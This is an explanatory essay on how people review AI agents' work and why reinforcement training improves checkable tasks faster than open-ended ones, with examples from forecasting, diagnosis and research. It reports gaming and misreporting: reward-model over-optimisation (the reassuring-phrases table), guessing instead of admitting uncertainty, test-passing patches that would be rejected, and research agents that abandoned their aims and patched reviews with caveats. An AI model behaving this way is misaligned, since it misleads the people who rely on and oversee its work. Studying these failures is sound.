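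**Planted errors** could keep reviewers alert, because people are worse at finding things that seldom appear. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searching cluttered images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Looks Fine to Me* also gives encouraging evidence. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their programs had really done, and the share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often, but more of their checks were relevant and they read the results better. Their confidence barely changed. Some of the gain may have come from practice.

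Planting faults also lets a company measure its own catch rate for the approval formula. If reviewers find 20 of 50 planted faults, their true catch rate is probably between about 27% and 54%. The planted faults have to resemble real ones, because reviewers who learn to spot missing amounts won't necessarily notice a missing promise. Someone must also remove every planted fault before it reaches a customer.

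**A second reviewer** helps if the two work separately. When each catches 40% of faults and approves 95% of sound work, requiring both approvals lowers the faulty share of approved work from 13.6% to 9.1%. This assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. On the timetable task, where only 8% of participants fixed the defect, two people working independently would catch it about 16% of the time. A second reviewer therefore helps least with the faults that are hardest to find, unless she knows something the first doesn't. For example, a colleague who remembers the espresso customer would help more than another supervisor looking at the same screen. The second reviewer may also check less carefully if she can see that the first has approved.

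**Recording one's own view first** gives the reviewer something to compare with the agent's proposal, but the evidence from the analysts is mixed. Those who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. The agent's overall influence was larger, at 72 points. A prior view may offer some protection, but the researchers didn't randomly assign who formed one, and analysts may have taken sides mainly on questions they felt sure about.

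Experimental evidence from other kinds of decision supports this. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested designs that make people think before they accept an AI's suggestion, including one that asks for the person's own answer first. These designs reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but people tended to dislike the ones that worked best. Anthropic's researchers also suggest that an agent could ask for the analyst's view first or make the best case for each option, though they haven't tested either idea.

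A reviewer who knows the case can quickly write down her own view. Before opening the agent's letter, the supervisor could note what she would give the espresso customer and what she would most want to say. If she would have thanked the customer for eleven years of business and the letter opens with the returns policy, she has a reason to change it that she would not have found by looking for errors.

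## Why training improves checkable work faster

Models can be trained on feedback about their work, such as test results, verdicts from AI judges, or thousands of supervisors' decisions to approve refunds. They learn fastest when this feedback is cheap to collect, immediate and correct. Programs can provide such feedback for much of mathematics and programming, but not for a letter to a long-standing customer.

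### Attempt, mark, update

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program marks the model's attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists the usual checks, which are an exact match with a known answer or a set of software tests, and notes that the method depends on having a right answer. One round works like this:

1. The model attempts a task several times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
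2. A program gives each attempt 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. An algorithm compares each mark with the group's average, then adjusts the model to make above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely.
4. The adjusted model moves on to new tasks.

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above it and each failure 0.25 below. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. So a task must be checkable and easy enough for the model to succeed occasionally. This may be one reason agents still complete under 1% of the hardest tier of *Agents' Last Exam*, although every task in it has a verifiable outcome.

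Training doesn't require an explanation of why an attempt succeeded. Over many tasks, steps that tend to lead to success become more common. But a thousand tasks with 16 attempts each require 16,000 marks, and a manager who spent two minutes marking each letter would need more than 500 hours. She would then have to start again, because the adjusted model writes different letters.

The kitchenware shop could use RLVR to teach an agent which refund to choose, using invented cases with known answers. The training would not score the tone of the letters, so it might leave the tone unchanged or change it by accident.

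Even when work can be checked automatically, the check can miss faults. METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written patches that pass a project's tests, yet a model trained on those tests would get full marks for all of them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a similar problem in mathematics, where marking answers only as right or wrong gives credit for correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

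### When the mark is a prediction

For work that no program can check, developers often ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model to predict their choices. A common formula for the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the reward model's scores. An answer that scores one point higher should win 73% of the time. The reward model then marks the main model's attempts in place of a person.

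People's choices are a noisy guide to quality. The assumptions that put the creative-writing experts' accuracy at about 85% when comparing literary passages put the general readers' at only about 66%. A developer would need about five experts or 25 general readers per comparison for the majority to be right 95% of the time, whereas a reliable checking program needs to run only once.

More ratings don't help if the reward model has learned the wrong pattern. Suppose it learns from letters with up to two reassuring phrases, and customers preferred the letters with more of them. It might conclude that every phrase adds a point. In this invented example, customers actually like two phrases best:

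| Reassuring phrases | Reward model's score | Customers' rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 |

Training improves the letters until they contain two phrases. Further training raises the reward model's score from 7 to 10, while the customers' rating falls from 7 to 2.5. The reward model was fairly accurate on the letters it learned from, but training led the agent to write letters unlike any of those. Developers can limit the damage by penalising large changes to the agent's model. They can also collect new ratings as the agent's letters change, though this takes more of people's time.

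A rubric makes the mark more explicit. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) combines several criteria into one reward, which in its simplest form is

r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ

Each c is 1 if the answer meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. RLVR is the special case with a single criterion, a match with the known answer. If stating the refund has a weight of 0.5, thanking the customer 0.3 and offering further help 0.2, a letter that does only the first two earns 0.8. The model can therefore learn from a group of letters even if none is perfect. But a four-page letter could earn full marks, because none of these criteria limits length.

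### Why guessing pays

Marking answers only as right or wrong can also train a model to guess instead of expressing uncertainty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Suppose a model has a probability p of guessing correctly, and a right answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. The expected scores are then

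guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

If a test gives zero for both a wrong answer and an admission of uncertainty, guessing scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests, including SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

The argument is about tests, but the same marking also encourages guessing in training. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, writing "I don't know" six times, guessing wrongly once and guessing correctly once. If only a correct answer earns a mark, the average is 0.125. The correct guess is 0.875 above that average, while the wrong guess and each "I don't know" are 0.125 below it. The training update therefore makes guessing more likely.

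Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for guessing becomes

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2 for this case, which doesn't match its formula.)

For example, suppose two models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and would guess a quarter of the others correctly. The cautious model answers only the 60 it knows and scores 60. The other also guesses the remaining 40, gets ten right and scores 70 under ordinary marking. With a three-point penalty for each wrong answer, it loses 90 points for its 30 wrong guesses and scores −20.

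Right-or-wrong marking also gives no credit for asking for clarification, which may help explain why agents ask too few questions. If the shop's agent thinks there is a 30% chance that "be flexible" means a cash refund, acting on that reading has an expected score of 0.3, while asking the manager scores zero unless the test supplies an answer. The HiL-Bench training changes this incentive by rewarding useful questions directly.

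The argument shows the direction of the incentive, but not how many errors it causes. Kalai and colleagues also omit two important features of office work from their model. It doesn't cover instructions whose meaning depends on unstated context, such as a question about "phones" from someone who means landlines. It also treats all errors as equally serious, although a wrong payment can do much more harm than a clumsy sentence.

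Preference training can also make models less truthful. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), reward models learn a common preference among raters for confident, fluent answers. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that preference training has reduced some errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Judgement that eventually gets a score

Agents are not poor forecasters, which suggests that the need for judgement is not itself the obstacle. A forecaster has to weigh conflicting reports, decide how far to trust a trend and settle on a probability, and no formula does this for most news events. But anyone can score the forecast once it is clear whether the event happened.

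*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of the ten best bots with ten professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The bots lost by 11.3 points per question in the third quarter of 2024 and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, but by only 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026.

For a yes-or-no question that turns out "yes", the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'. If the professionals gave the event 60%, a 20-point deficit would mean the bots gave it about 49%, and a 0.26-point deficit would mean they gave it 59.8%.

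The summer difference could easily be due to chance, though that doesn't prove the two teams are equally good. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot, and a team of all 274 bots lost by 12.08 points, so only the best bots are close to the professionals. It is also unclear from the results how much of the improvement came from training, because better general models, better search and adjustments by the bots' makers could all have contributed. Scores help with all of these by letting developers see which version did better.

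It is disputed whether AI has matched superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The Forecasting Research Institute reports results from its own test in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, replied in *Not So Fast* that language models hadn't equalled them in its client work, though it calls this a small sample.

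On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters receive the current prediction market price, which is already a good forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that, of the forecasters with enough results to test, 442 did worse than that price and none reliably beat it. The superforecasters' combined forecast didn't reliably beat it either, so this doesn't show that people are ahead. It suggests that a high score on these questions may partly reflect knowing when not to change the market price.

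AI models have also done worse on forecasting questions that are harder to score. A conditional question, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, can be scored only if the condition comes true. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI models significantly worse at these than at ordinary questions. This fits the view that training improves checkable work faster, but the models also seemed to misunderstand what a conditional question was.

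Causal questions can't be scored in ordinary life. Nobody can observe whether the espresso customer would have come back if the same refund had arrived with a warmer letter. Alexander describes how researchers get around this with the strategy game *Freeciv*. They reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which makes causal judgement checkable, at least inside the game.

Medical diagnosis is another kind of judgement that can be scored. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, debate possible diagnoses and choose one. According to 박 (2026), *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, the system was right on 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. Generalist doctors were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches,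 and 22% without. On emergency-department cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%.

Choosing the next test requires judgement and depends on earlier results, so the study is good evidence that agents can handle judgement and branching together. But 凤凰网 notes that the comparison left out the specialists or teams who usually handle such difficult cases. It also attributes much of the system's improvement to stronger underlying models. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation didn't establish what would happen to patients. A correct diagnosis receives full credit even if a real patient would have refused the test or misunderstood the diagnosis.

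Judgement alone therefore doesn't prevent rapid progress. But forecasting and diagnosis have advantages besides a score. The question is usually exact, most of the evidence is in writing, and there are many past cases with known outcomes. Any of these could explain why agents do better at forecasting and diagnosis than at interpreting a manager's note.

### Research without a score

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Its main evidence is a study that gave agents research questions with no automatic grading.

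In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each, $3,000 to spend on reasoning, and further credit for experiments. The original authors then reviewed Claude's papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers scored their papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and clearly rejected both. The agents had proposed directions much like the researchers' own, then dismissed them after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They used less than half of their reasoning budget and exceeded the length limit for the papers.

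A lack of feedback during the work doesn't fully explain these failures. The agents asked for AI reviews dozens of times, and the reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. None of the reviews recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiment. One possible reason is that training has rarely rewarded them for throwing away days of work and starting again, but the study didn't test this.

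Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had already chosen their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first harness is unlikely to be the main cause. Stronger models have since appeared.

The study is good evidence of a gap between agents' engineering ability and their research judgement in mid-2026, but it can't show that the gap is growing. That would take repeated tests, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to run. Scores on some work that is harder to check have also risen quickly, including those METR's maintainers gave for code quality.

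Open-ended research is also hard to use for training because reviewers disagree about its quality. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a leading AI conference sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second run. A model trained on single verdicts like these would often get a reward or a penalty by luck.

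### Other explanations

Missing context explains much of agents' failure on vague instructions, but less of their failure to act or follow up. Claude Opus 4.6 solved more than twice as many of HiL-Bench's database tasks when it was given all the information as when it had to ask for it. But in about half of the failures in OptionWorld, the test of personal assistants, the agent had already obtained all the main facts in time.

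Most agents also don't **learn on the job**. An employee who has written letters for the same manager for two years has absorbed hundreds of small corrections. An agent usually starts each case with the same model and whatever notes the harness supplies. If this is the main problem, an agent that keeps learning from one manager's corrections should improve even when its work can't be marked automatically. Repeated correction uncovered unwritten conventions at the delivery company, but the resulting program didn't consistently beat a model without rules.

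**Too few recorded examples** could slow improvement just as too few marks do. Public code comes with tests, revisions and discussions of what went wrong. When a manager makes an exception, especially by phone, the refund may be the only record. The best evidence for this explanation is that fine-tuning a model on an author's complete works made expert readers prefer its prose, although no program had marked that prose. Checkability therefore can't be the only limit.

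Kapoor and colleagues expect slow organisational change to determine the pace of AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities does. Slow change could explain why a shop gains little from a capable agent, but not why an agent fails a test in a simulated workspace with the tools provided.

But an organisation can make its work easier to check. If the kitchenware shop required staff to enter every promise in a field on the customer's order, a program could find the promise made to the espresso customer and check whether the agent had kept it. The field would also give the agent the context it lacked and leave a record of past promises for training. Because the explanations overlap, the shop couldn't tell which was right if the agent improved after this change.

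### Training on open-ended work

Researchers are trying to score work that has no answer key. When they use rubrics, most of the effort goes into writing good criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes one method that collects criteria for each question from the web. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) draw on subject experts instead.

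The survey also reports that, in one study, training with verifiable marks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones worked better than either alone. If the judge that supplied the training marks also measures the improvement, a higher score may mean only that the model has learned what that judge rewards. To find out whether people prefer the new answers to open questions, people who haven't seen the rubric would need to compare them with answers from before training.

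*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses citations as a training signal. A model called Scientific Judge learns to predict which of two papers attracted more citations from their titles and abstracts. Its judgements then provide the reward for training a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas.

Citations reflect the reactions of many researchers over several years, so they contain information that a quick rating doesn't. But fashionable topics and well-known authors also attract more citations. Scientific Judge also learns from the abstracts of finished papers, which usually report results, and then scores ideas that nobody has tried. When Si, Hashimoto and Yang had researchers carry out untested ideas, experts' ratings of the proposals were mostly weak predictors of how the projects turned out. A high score from Scientific Judge therefore can't replace a similar experiment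 with Scientific Thinker's ideas.

Citations also measure the taste of a whole field. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) aims to learn the taste of individual scientists, which is closer to what the shop needs from its manager's letters. But an individual leaves far fewer examples than a field and may change her mind.

Simulated users give an agent unlimited practice in conversation, and the gains are easy to measure if a program can mark the final task. CLEAT, the method that trains an agent to value its questions, raised scores on travel planning this way. But both the training and the tests used simulated users, so the gains show that the agent got better at working with them, not necessarily with people. In the planning experiment with human participants, people were far more likely than the simulated user to leave out the fact that would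 have corrected a faulty plan. An agent trained only with simulated users like that one would get little practice at asking a second time.
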